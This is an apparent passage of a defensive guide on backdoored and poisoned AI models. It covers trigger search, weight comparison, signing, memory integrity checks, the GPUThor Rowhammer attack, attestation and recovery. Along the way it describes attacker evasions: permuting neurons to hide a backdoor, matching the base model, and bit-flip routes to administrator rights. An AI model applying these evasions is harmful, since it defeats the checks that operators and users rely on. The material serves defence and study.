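A defender who knows what behaviour to look for can test a long list of possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts and measured how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, they had added it to the list themselves, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure the list includes it. Trying every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 24,000 would mean testing 576 million candidates.

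The search also produced many false leads. In one model meant to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the answer to "safe". In another, 344 candidates were more effective than the real trigger at making the model comply with harmful requests. Many such strings are jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training without a backdoor. The researchers could filter out most of them by measuring how the input and the parameters together affect the behaviour. They also tried three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger, but none ever recovered the real one.

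### Comparing a model with the one it came from

If a supplier fine-tuned a public base model, a defender can compare the two models' parameters. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract the base model's weights from those of the suspect model. They find the main directions of the difference in each layer and translate them into ranked lists of words. If fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top.

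The researchers' best method placed a word related to the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. All the backdoors were in versions of one 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to read the lists and decide which entries were suspicious. They give no false positive rate and don't claim to have built a complete detector.

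A variant of the method that searches for the trigger phrase ranked it just as high in a control model as in the backdoored one. The control model had no backdoor, but it had seen the phrase because it was trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high-ranking phrase is therefore only a candidate, and the auditor has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

An attacker who expects this comparison can reorder a layer's neurons together with their weights. The model's answers stay the same, but subtracting the base model's weights then compares neurons that don't correspond. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that reordering hides the backdoor from their weight comparison but not from methods that compare the two models' internal signals or outputs on ordinary text. The attacker can defeat those methods by training the model to match the base model on inputs without the trigger.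 No method in the study resisted both techniques.

However, matching the base model can make the backdoor harder to build. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar technique and had an average success rate of about 68% for backdoors that made answers more negative, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. For backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, the average success rate was only 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary training. At 8 billion parameters, the technique badly damaged the models' general abilities.

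| Method | What the defender needs | Result on poisoned models | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model files | Detected 41 of 47 | None among 13 clean models |
| List of possible triggers, Hughes and colleagues | Access to the model, knowledge of the harmful behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests | No overall rate; many other strings also worked |
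| Comparison of weights, Petrowitsch and colleagues | The weights of the model and its base model | Related word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate; it ranks words and doesn't classify models |

None of these methods requires the training data, so someone who downloads a model can use them. A customer who can only send requests to a hosted model cannot use Microsoft's scanner or compare weights.

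Detectors often work less well on attacks they weren't designed for. BEAT, a detector designed for backdoors that disable safety training, had an average AUROC of 99.6% in its original tests (100% means perfect separation of poisoned and clean cases). *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested it on backdoors in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. These backdoors made models misclassify text, and BEAT failed on them.

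*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem across a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Statistical analysis of weights was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had a reference set, but was much less effective on large ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably more successful but required more computation. The teams also found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that work like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. Such a shortcut is a real weakness, but finding one is not evidence of an attacker.

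Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search. Microsoft's scanner reduces this problem for some fixed-phrase triggers because it extracts candidate triggers from the model. It doesn't solve it for triggers that depend on a topic or a situation.

### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but the persistence experiments described earlier show that it may also leave the backdoor intact. Pruning removes parts of the network that seem unnecessary for its ordinary work, so it works only if the backdoor is in those parts.

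Hughes and colleagues found that the effect of pruning a model depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers. Removing half the attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to each other, reduced the average success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that made answers more negative, removing half of the network's larger components lowered the success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. When the researchers removed 90% of the network, the rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

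More specialised methods also fail to stop every attack. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to generate likely triggers for its defence. Across four kinds of attack, average success rates after the defence were between 8% and 29%, while the models kept 96.3% of their original accuracy. The defence worked least well against triggers based on sentence structure. Even at a success rate of 8%, an attacker who can try ten times would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

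OWASP AI Exchange describes another approach, selective amnesia. The defender first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, which erases both its task and the backdoor. Training on correct labels then restores the task. This can work with as little as 0.1% as much data as the original training, and on a handwritten-digit dataset it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. Large language models have many more abilities to restore, so the result may not apply to them.

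Reese and colleagues regard removing poisoning completely without harming a model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. Retraining from a trustworthy checkpoint saved before the attack is therefore safer than trying to repair the poisoned model, provided the developer has found and removed the cause.

### What a model signature covers

After testing, the developer needs to make sure users receive the approved files. With model signing, the developer attaches a cryptographic signature that recipients can check. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how this works in tools from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The tool hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes and file paths in a manifest, which the developer signs. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

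If an intruder on a model hub changes $w$ from 0 to −5, the hash of the weight file no longer matches. If the intruder also changes the hash in the manifest, the signature check fails. Signing also protects any tokenizer or chat template in the signed folder. It therefore stops attackers who alter a model between the developer and the recipient, unless they can also sign as the developer. Neither signing nor hashing stops an insider who poisoned the model before release, because the hash and signature are computed from the already poisoned file.

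The signature also doesn't cover anything outside the manifest. A separately downloaded adapter needs its own signature, as does a copy that a volunteer has converted to another format such as GGUF. The recipient has to know whose signature to expect, since an impostor can publish a poisoned model signed with their own key.

A standard for model signing now exists, although OWASP AI Exchange's page on development-time threats still describes one as future work. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing tools in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). It presented the specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June (OpenSSF, 2025).

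The model-signing tools can sign models of any format or size. Developers can use Sigstore, their own certificates or a simple key pair, and OpenSSF uses the same signature format for all three. The latest version found, 1.1.1, dates from October 2025, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still lists it as early-stage (alpha) software. Some companies already rely on the specification, including NVIDIA, which has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

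When OpenSSF announced the specification, it still planned to add information such as training data sources, the hardware used and compliance with regulations. Signing this information would protect it against later changes but wouldn't show that it was accurate.

### Records and the check at loading

Many organisations record a model's origin in an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the model's components. It can include the base model, datasets, adapters, software dependencies and their hashes. OWASP's CycloneDX format has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5. OWASP AI Exchange notes that such a list "blocks nothing until an organization builds a gate", meaning a review or an automatic check that acts on it. A deployment tool could reject any model whose signature fails or whose hashes differ from the approved list.

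The program that loads a model should verify the file immediately before using it, and nobody should be able to change the file between the two steps. Suppose instead that the tool verifies a model on Monday and copies it to a shared disk, and the servers load it on Friday. An intruder who changes the file on Wednesday gets past the check. Preventing this is especially important for pickle files, because they can contain code.

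Checking very large models takes time. At two gigabytes per second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes a little over eight minutes, about as long as LMSYS needed to load Ling-2.6-1T from disk. Several processors can share the work if the disk is fast enough. An operator who skips the check to start the service faster loses protection against an intruder who has changed the stored file.

### What suppliers and recipients can do

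The recipient of a model cannot protect its parameters before delivery. Only the supplier can separate data preparation from training, restrict access to checkpoints, require approval for code changes and log each run. The supplier is also responsible for filtering the training data and splitting it among several models, because normally only the supplier has that data. The supplier should sign the release and publish what recipients need to check the signature. Signing an earlier version as well would let recipients compare it with the final model.

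Recipients can choose suppliers whose security practices they have reviewed, and require audits and incident reporting in the contract. They can verify signatures, scan the files for suspicious commands and list the network's layers without loading the model. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends running less trusted models in an isolated environment and watching for unexpected network connections or file access. This could reveal malicious code, but it would reveal a backdoor only if the tester happened to use the trigger.

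*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download models can only send inputs and observe outputs. This understates what they can do, since a downloaded open model includes its weights. Many users may lack the expertise to examine the weights, but an organisation that uses the model for important decisions can hire an expert. But recipients usually cannot obtain the training data or proof that an earlier version was clean.

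A recipient who fine-tunes, compresses or converts the model also takes on some of the supplier's responsibilities. The new parameters do not match the supplier's signature, and the changes may have activated a backdoor. The recipient should repeat the behavioural tests and scans on the new version, then sign it as the reference copy for the servers that will run it.

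## Controls on the live system

A signature check at loading shows that the parameters were correct when the serving software read them from disk. They may then stay in memory for weeks, where an intruder can overwrite them or a tenant can flip some of their bits. An operator can keep checking the parameters, use hardware that makes them harder to change, and limit the harm an altered model can do.

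### Repeated checks of the parameters in memory

The operator can divide the reference copy into blocks, record a hash of each one, and have a program regularly hash the same blocks in memory and compare the results. A model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit form takes up 16 gigabytes, or 16,000 blocks of one megabyte. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up about half a megabyte. If one doesn't match, the operator knows which megabyte to examine. The operator needs to record new hashes after every legitimate update.

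More frequent checks use more computing time that could go to answering requests. Suppose the program hashes two gigabytes per second, so a full pass over 16 gigabytes of parameters takes 8 seconds. If the operator gives it 1% of the machine's time, each pass takes 800 seconds. A lasting change then goes unnoticed for 400 seconds on average, and for 800 at most. Giving it 10% of the time reduces these figures to 40 and 80 seconds.

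An intruder can also restore the original parameters before the next check. If the program checks each block every $T$ seconds and the change lasts for $d$ seconds, where $d$ is less than $T$, the chance of detecting it is

$$P = \frac{d}{T}.$$

A change that lasts 80 seconds has a 10% chance of being detected if the checks are 800 seconds apart. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid detection by making the change just after a check, so the program should check the blocks at unpredictable times. A tenant is much less able to undo a change, because vulnerable memory cells usually flip in only one direction.

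Checking a random sample of blocks takes less work than a full pass and works well against large changes. If an intruder has replaced the whole model, the first block checked will almost certainly differ from the original. Small changes are harder to find this way. If the 12 bit flips of the CogBias attack are in 12 different blocks, a random 1% sample has about an 11% chance of including at least one. After 20 samples, the chance is 91%.

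Researchers have also tried to save time by using a simpler checksum instead of a full hash. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides a network's 8-bit parameters into groups and records two bits that depend on the sum of each group. If a group's bits later differ from the recorded ones, RADAR sets the whole group to zero, which usually does less damage than leaving the altered values in place.

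For example, the sign classifier stores its parameters as 100, −50 and 0, which add up to 50. Flipping the leftmost bit of $w$ changes the sum to −78. A check that records only how many whole multiples of 128 the sum contains, rounding down, would detect this, because the recorded number changes from 0 to −1. It would miss a flip of the lowest bit, which changes the sum to 51 but does little harm. But if the attacker flips the leftmost bits of both $w$ and the −50, the parameters become 100, 78 and −128, and the sum is still 50. RADAR makes such pairs harder to find by grouping parameters from scattered positions and using a secret key to reverse the signs of some of them in the sum. A cryptographic hash doesn't have this weakness, but takes longer to compute.

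*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) saves time by checking only the layers where bit flips do the most damage. An attacker who can identify those layers could look for useful flips in the others. Both methods date from when researchers mainly studied bit flips in image classifiers, so an operator of a large language model would have to measure their overhead and detection rate again.

An intruder with administrator rights can alter the checking program, so these checks work best against tenants and against intruders who can access only the serving process.

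### How error-correcting memory works

Error-correcting memory checks data each time a program reads it, so an attacker cannot exploit a gap between checks. On NVIDIA's workstation cards, it seems to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. NVIDIA doesn't publish the details, so Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred them in *GPUThor* from how the cards responded to errors.

In a simplified version of the code, each bit in the 16-byte block has a number. The hardware takes the numbers of all the bits that are 1 and combines them with "exclusive or", which compares binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ. It stores the result, and also whether the block contains an odd or even number of 1s. When a program reads the block, the hardware repeats the calculation and compares the new results with the stored ones.

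If bit 5 has flipped, the two results differ by 5 and the count of 1s has changed from odd to even or the reverse. The hardware therefore flips bit 5 back. If bits 5 and 9 have both flipped, the results differ by 12 (0101 combined with 1001 is 1100), but the count is odd or even as before. This shows that two bits are wrong but not which two, since bits 4 and 8 would also give 12, so the hardware reports an error that it cannot correct.

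With three flips, in bits 3, 5 and 9, the results differ by 15 and the count has changed. This looks the same as a single flip in bit 15. The hardware therefore flips bit 15, which was correct, so the block now has four wrong bits and the program continues normally.

Error correction uses 6.25% of the memory on these cards, and Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report that it can slow machine-learning workloads on an A6000 by up to 10%. Some operators may leave it off for these reasons. Amazon's and Google's cloud services let customers switch it off on rented graphics cards, according to Lin and colleagues.

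### GPUThor

Earlier Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards caused so few bit flips that two rarely occurred in the same 16-byte block. They spent much of their time accessing decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in protection. GPUThor accesses the rows next to its target much more often than the decoys, and up to 6.6 times as often as earlier attacks did.

Lin and colleagues tested it on four NVIDIA cards, hammering four banks of memory on each with error correction off. They also compared how long an ordinary program took to gain administrator rights on the machine using it and using GPUHammer's hammering method.

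| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips | Time to administrator rights, GPUHammer method | Time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

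GPUHammer caused only about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. The increase matters for error correction because double flips become more common much faster than single ones. If $n$ flips occur at random among $N$ blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

$$\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

One bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks, and GPUThor caused an average of 14,311 flips per bank. The formula gives about 12 double flips per bank, or 49 in four banks, close to the 53 observed. With GPUHammer's two flips per bank, the expected number is practically zero. By the same formula, ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many double flips.

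The researchers could switch on error correction only for the A6000, which was in their laboratory, because the cloud provider hosting the other three cards didn't offer the option. With error correction on, hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour, and one triple flip that the hardware miscorrected. Each uncorrectable error stopped all the programs on the card until someone reset it. If each reset takes 18 minutes, an attacker can keep the card out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

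An attacker can also use errors that the hardware detects. After an uncorrectable error, programs on the A6000 kept running for about 10 milliseconds and could still use the corrupted data. Lin's group corrupted a page-table entry this way and gained administrator rights on the host machine within that time. This worked only when the machine's IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory that a device can access, was off. The miscorrected triple flip gave them administrator rights even with the IOMMU on, because the hardware didn't stop the program. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

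For model poisoning, the main danger is this control of the machine. A single silent triple flip in four banks gives an attacker almost no choice of which parameter to change, whereas someone with administrator rights can rewrite every parameter. Lin and colleagues didn't alter a model in these tests.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained administrator rights on all four cards with error correction enabled. The experiments support this only for the A6000, although the A5000's 306 double flips suggest that it would be an easier target.

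All four cards use GDDR6 memory. GPUThor caused no flips on the other cards the researchers tried, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30. Those cards may be better protected, or they may need different patterns of access. The A30 uses HBM2, a type of stacked memory found in data-centre cards. The researchers argue that a triple flip would also get past the error correction on an A100, which uses stacked memory too, but they haven't caused any flips in such memory. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could take over the cards that run most large models.

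### NVIDIA's response to GPUThor

The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026, and The Next Web dates the company's security notice to 21 August. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but together with the IOMMU, because neither should be the only protection. NVIDIA also recommends using data-centre cards where security matters most, reviewing how customers share cards, and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem.

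Lin's group reports gaps in monitoring. The card's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. An operator can also see when the card replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare, but the card does this only after an uncorrectable error, not after a miscorrected triple flip. A sudden rise in corrected errors is still a useful warning, since an attacker has to hammer a lot to find suitable bits.

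Better protection would require new hardware, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts how often a program activates each row. In the meantime, operators of the four cards can reduce the risk by not running untrusted programs on them. The researchers planned to keep the attack code private until 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web.

### Trusted execution environments

Error correction protects against faults, but it doesn't stop an intruder with administrator rights from changing the parameters through ordinary writes. A trusted execution environment uses hardware to block even the machine's administrators from accessing the model. OWASP AI Exchange lists trusted execution environments among its controls for live parameters, along with access control, checksums and encryption.

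Suppose the sign company runs its classifier on rented machines. To produce an attestation, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer put in the chip. The company compares these hashes with those of its approved software and sends photographs only if they match. It should include a new random number in each request and check that the number appears in the reply. Otherwise, an attacker who has changed the software could send back an old attestation from before the change.

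The attestation may not cover the model. Hardware normally measures the software that starts in the environment, and the parameters often arrive later as data. The approved software therefore has to hash the model file when loading it and add the hash to the attestation. If an administrator has changed $w$ to −5 in the file, the company will see a different hash and can refuse to use the server.

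A model can also be poisoned after it is loaded. If the approved software includes an unprotected function for replacing weights, an intruder can use it to load a poisoned model. A new attestation will still show the approved software and, unless the software hashes the parameters again, the approved model. The same applies to a flaw in the serving software, as in the NEAR AI breach, where the attacker's code ran inside the protected environment. Repeatedly checking the parameters is therefore useful inside such an environment too, and it is safer there because the machine's administrator cannot easily alter the checking program.

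Much of the slowdown on current graphics cards comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the card. Loading a large model means moving all its parameters, so it can take noticeably longer. Once the parameters are on the card, the slowdown should be smaller for requests that need a lot of calculation but little data transfer, such as long answers from a large language model. Operators should measure the slowdown with their own mix of requests.

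Physical attacks have weakened the case for relying on attestation alone. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. They recovered attestation keys from the recordings, which let them forge statements from protected environments, including those that NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on. *Battering RAM* (2025) used a similar device on older DDR4 memory to redirect memory requests and gain access to protected data.

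A remote tenant cannot carry out such attacks, because someone has to open the machine and install the device. The attacks matter most to a customer who uses attestation to protect against the cloud operator. That customer also has to consider who can enter the data centre, which an attestation doesn't show.

### Comparing answers with the reference model

A customer or auditor who cannot inspect the server can still send the same prompts to the live service and to a trusted copy of the approved release, and compare the answers. This can also reveal changes that a hash of the parameters would miss, such as an altered chat template, a swapped output table or GPUBreach's change to a mathematics library.

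The answers won't always be identical even if nobody has tampered with the service. Language models usually choose each token at random from several likely ones, and small rounding differences between machines can change the choice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore collects many answers from both sources and tests statistically whether they could come from the same model. *DiFR* (2025) requires more cooperation from the operator, who has to share the random seed behind each answer. The auditor can then work out which token the reference model would have chosen at each step, and only has to allow for rounding differences.

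Such comparisons work well for changes that affect most answers. BitHydra makes nearly all answers run to the length limit, so an auditor would need only a few prompts to notice it. CogBias changes opinions on one subject, so an auditor who never asks about it could easily miss the attack.

Backdoors with a rare trigger are even harder to detect. In the sign classifier, comparing scores on ordinary photographs would never reveal the white-square backdoor. If a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts and an auditor sends 1,000 such prompts a day, the auditor has a 0.1% chance of including the trigger each day and about a 31% chance over a year.

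The operator could instead rerun some of users' real requests, which include the attacker's. In the invented service with 100,000 requests a day, rerunning 1% of them also means 1,000 comparisons. If all the copies have the backdoor and the attacker uses the trigger 100 times, the operator has about a 63% chance of rerunning at least one of those requests. If the attacker needs the trigger only once, the chance is 1%. The operator also has to keep users' requests long enough to rerun them, which may conflict with privacy promises.

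If only one of the service's 200 copies has changed, about five of the auditor's 1,000 prompts will reach it. Recording which server gave each answer lets the auditor examine those five together. If the release itself is poisoned, the trusted copy has the same backdoor, so its answers will match the live copies' answers even when a prompt contains the trigger.

### Separating tenants and restricting access

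Giving each customer a whole graphics card prevents Rowhammer attacks between customers on that card, but a customer who needs only a quarter of a card has to pay for all of it. An operator could reserve whole cards for models whose errors would do serious harm.

Giving each tenant a whole card doesn't protect against hostile code that the operator runs itself, for example in a downloaded package. GPUThor's test with error correction on used an ordinary program running alone on the machine, not a tenant attacking a neighbour. The operator should therefore run untrusted code on separate machines from important models, and check that the IOMMU is on.

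Functions that load adapters or replace weights should be reachable only from a separate administrative network. If the service never needs them while it is running, the operator should switch them off. Otherwise, the serving software should require a separate key for them and record who used them, when, and the hash of what they loaded. A key does not protect against flaws that attackers can exploit without logging in, such as the Triton chain, so operators also need to install security updates quickly. The serving process should have read-only access to the model store, so that an attacker who takes over the process cannot also change the copy it will load after a restart.

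The operator should treat the text and code around the model like its parameters. This means hashing the system prompt, chat template, tokenizer, label file and filter settings, checking the hashes at each start, and requiring a second person to approve changes.

Data that the application keeps adding to needs other controls, because it has no fixed version to compare it with. For an agent's stored memories, OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording which agent or session wrote each entry, when, and from what source. Agents should be able to write only to the parts of the store they need. An operator that also keeps a log nobody can edit can restore the memory to its state before an attack. In the earlier example of the false return policy, the log would show which support request the policy came from and which other entries came from the same source. OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges that hostile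 entries are still difficult to tell from legitimate ones when the memory holds very many entries.

### Limiting what the model may do

All the checks so far can miss a poisoned model. The operator can reduce the damage by giving the model only the access it needs, a principle that the OWASP AI Exchange calls "least model privilege". Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, since an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

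Pallakonda and colleagues trained a backdoor that made an agent upload the user's credentials from 2026 onwards. The upload fails if the agent runs in an environment that can connect only to two approved addresses, and there is nothing to upload if the environment contains no credentials. A similar restriction on connections would stop the agent built by Hu and colleagues from downloading the attacker's script. In both cases, the operator doesn't need to know that the model has a backdoor, or whether someone planted it before or after release.

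OWASP AI Exchange gives an example of an agent that a user persuades, over eight messages, to explore the file system. The agent's environment blocks access outside one folder, so its command returns nothing. In this example the user manipulates the agent through conversation, but the restriction would work just as well on an agent with altered parameters.

Some harmful actions look like the model's ordinary work. An insurer's model has to be able to approve claims, so a backdoor that makes it approve fraudulent ones stays within the model's permissions. The insurer could let the model approve claims only up to 500 euros and send larger ones to an employee. An attacker could then submit many small claims, so the insurer should also limit the total that the model can approve per customer and per day. Each limit adds work for employees or slows the service, and a model with very broad duties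 is hard to restrict usefully.

### Recovering from an attack

An operator who suspects that a model has changed should take the affected server out of service without restarting it and save a copy of its memory as evidence. The operator can then compare the parameters in memory and on disk with the reference copy. Together, the two results indicate where the problem is.

| Parameters in memory | File on disk | Likely cause | Remedy |
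|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Matches | Change in memory | Reload from disk |
| Differ | Differs | Altered file, already loaded | Restore the file, then reload all affected copies |
| Match | Differs | Altered file, not yet loaded | Restore the file before anything restarts |
| Match | Matches | Change outside the parameters, or a poisoned release | Restore the prompt, template, adapters and code, then test again |

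In the first case, reloading takes seconds or minutes and removes the altered parameters. A tenant who is still on the machine can repeat the flips, though, so the operator should move the model to other hardware. If an intruder had administrator rights, the operator has to rebuild the machine from trusted software and replace any passwords and keys stored on it. Resetting a graphics card after a GPUThor attack isn't enough, because the attacker keeps administrator rights on the host even after the program that gained them crashes.

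The altered copy's earlier answers may also need correcting. If one of the 200 copies was altered for three days, it answered about 1,500 requests. An operator who recorded which server handled each request can rerun those 1,500 on a clean copy and look for important differences. Without such records, the operator would have to consider all 300,000 requests from those days. The operator should also remove the altered copy's answers from any data collected for further training.

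If everything matches and the harmful behaviour continues after the operator has restored the surrounding text and code, the release itself is probably poisoned. Saved copies of the suspicious requests are useful because they may contain the trigger.

The quickest remedy for a poisoned release is to return to an earlier version, but the developer has to choose one from before the attack. Suppose a company has released versions 1 to 4 and noticed the poisoning in version 4. Its records show that poisoned photographs entered the dataset between versions 2 and 3. Version 3 is therefore suspect, even if nobody has complained about it, and the company should go back to version 2. If it cannot establish when the attack happened, it has no good reason to trust any of the four.

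An older version may lack later safety improvements, and adapters trained for version 4 may not work properly with version 2. The company cannot replace copies of version 3 or 4 that customers have downloaded, so it has to tell those customers which versions are affected and publish the hashes.

If no earlier version is both clean and good enough, the company has to remove the cause and retrain, from a clean checkpoint if it has one. For a large model, this can take weeks. In the meantime, the company can switch off the functions where the backdoor could do the most harm, or have people approve the model's actions. A filter that blocks the known trigger can also help, but the attacker may have taught the model other triggers that nobody has found.

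A customer that received the model from a supplier can return to an earlier version it has kept or switch to another model, but it usually needs the supplier to find out when the poisoning happened and to retrain the model.
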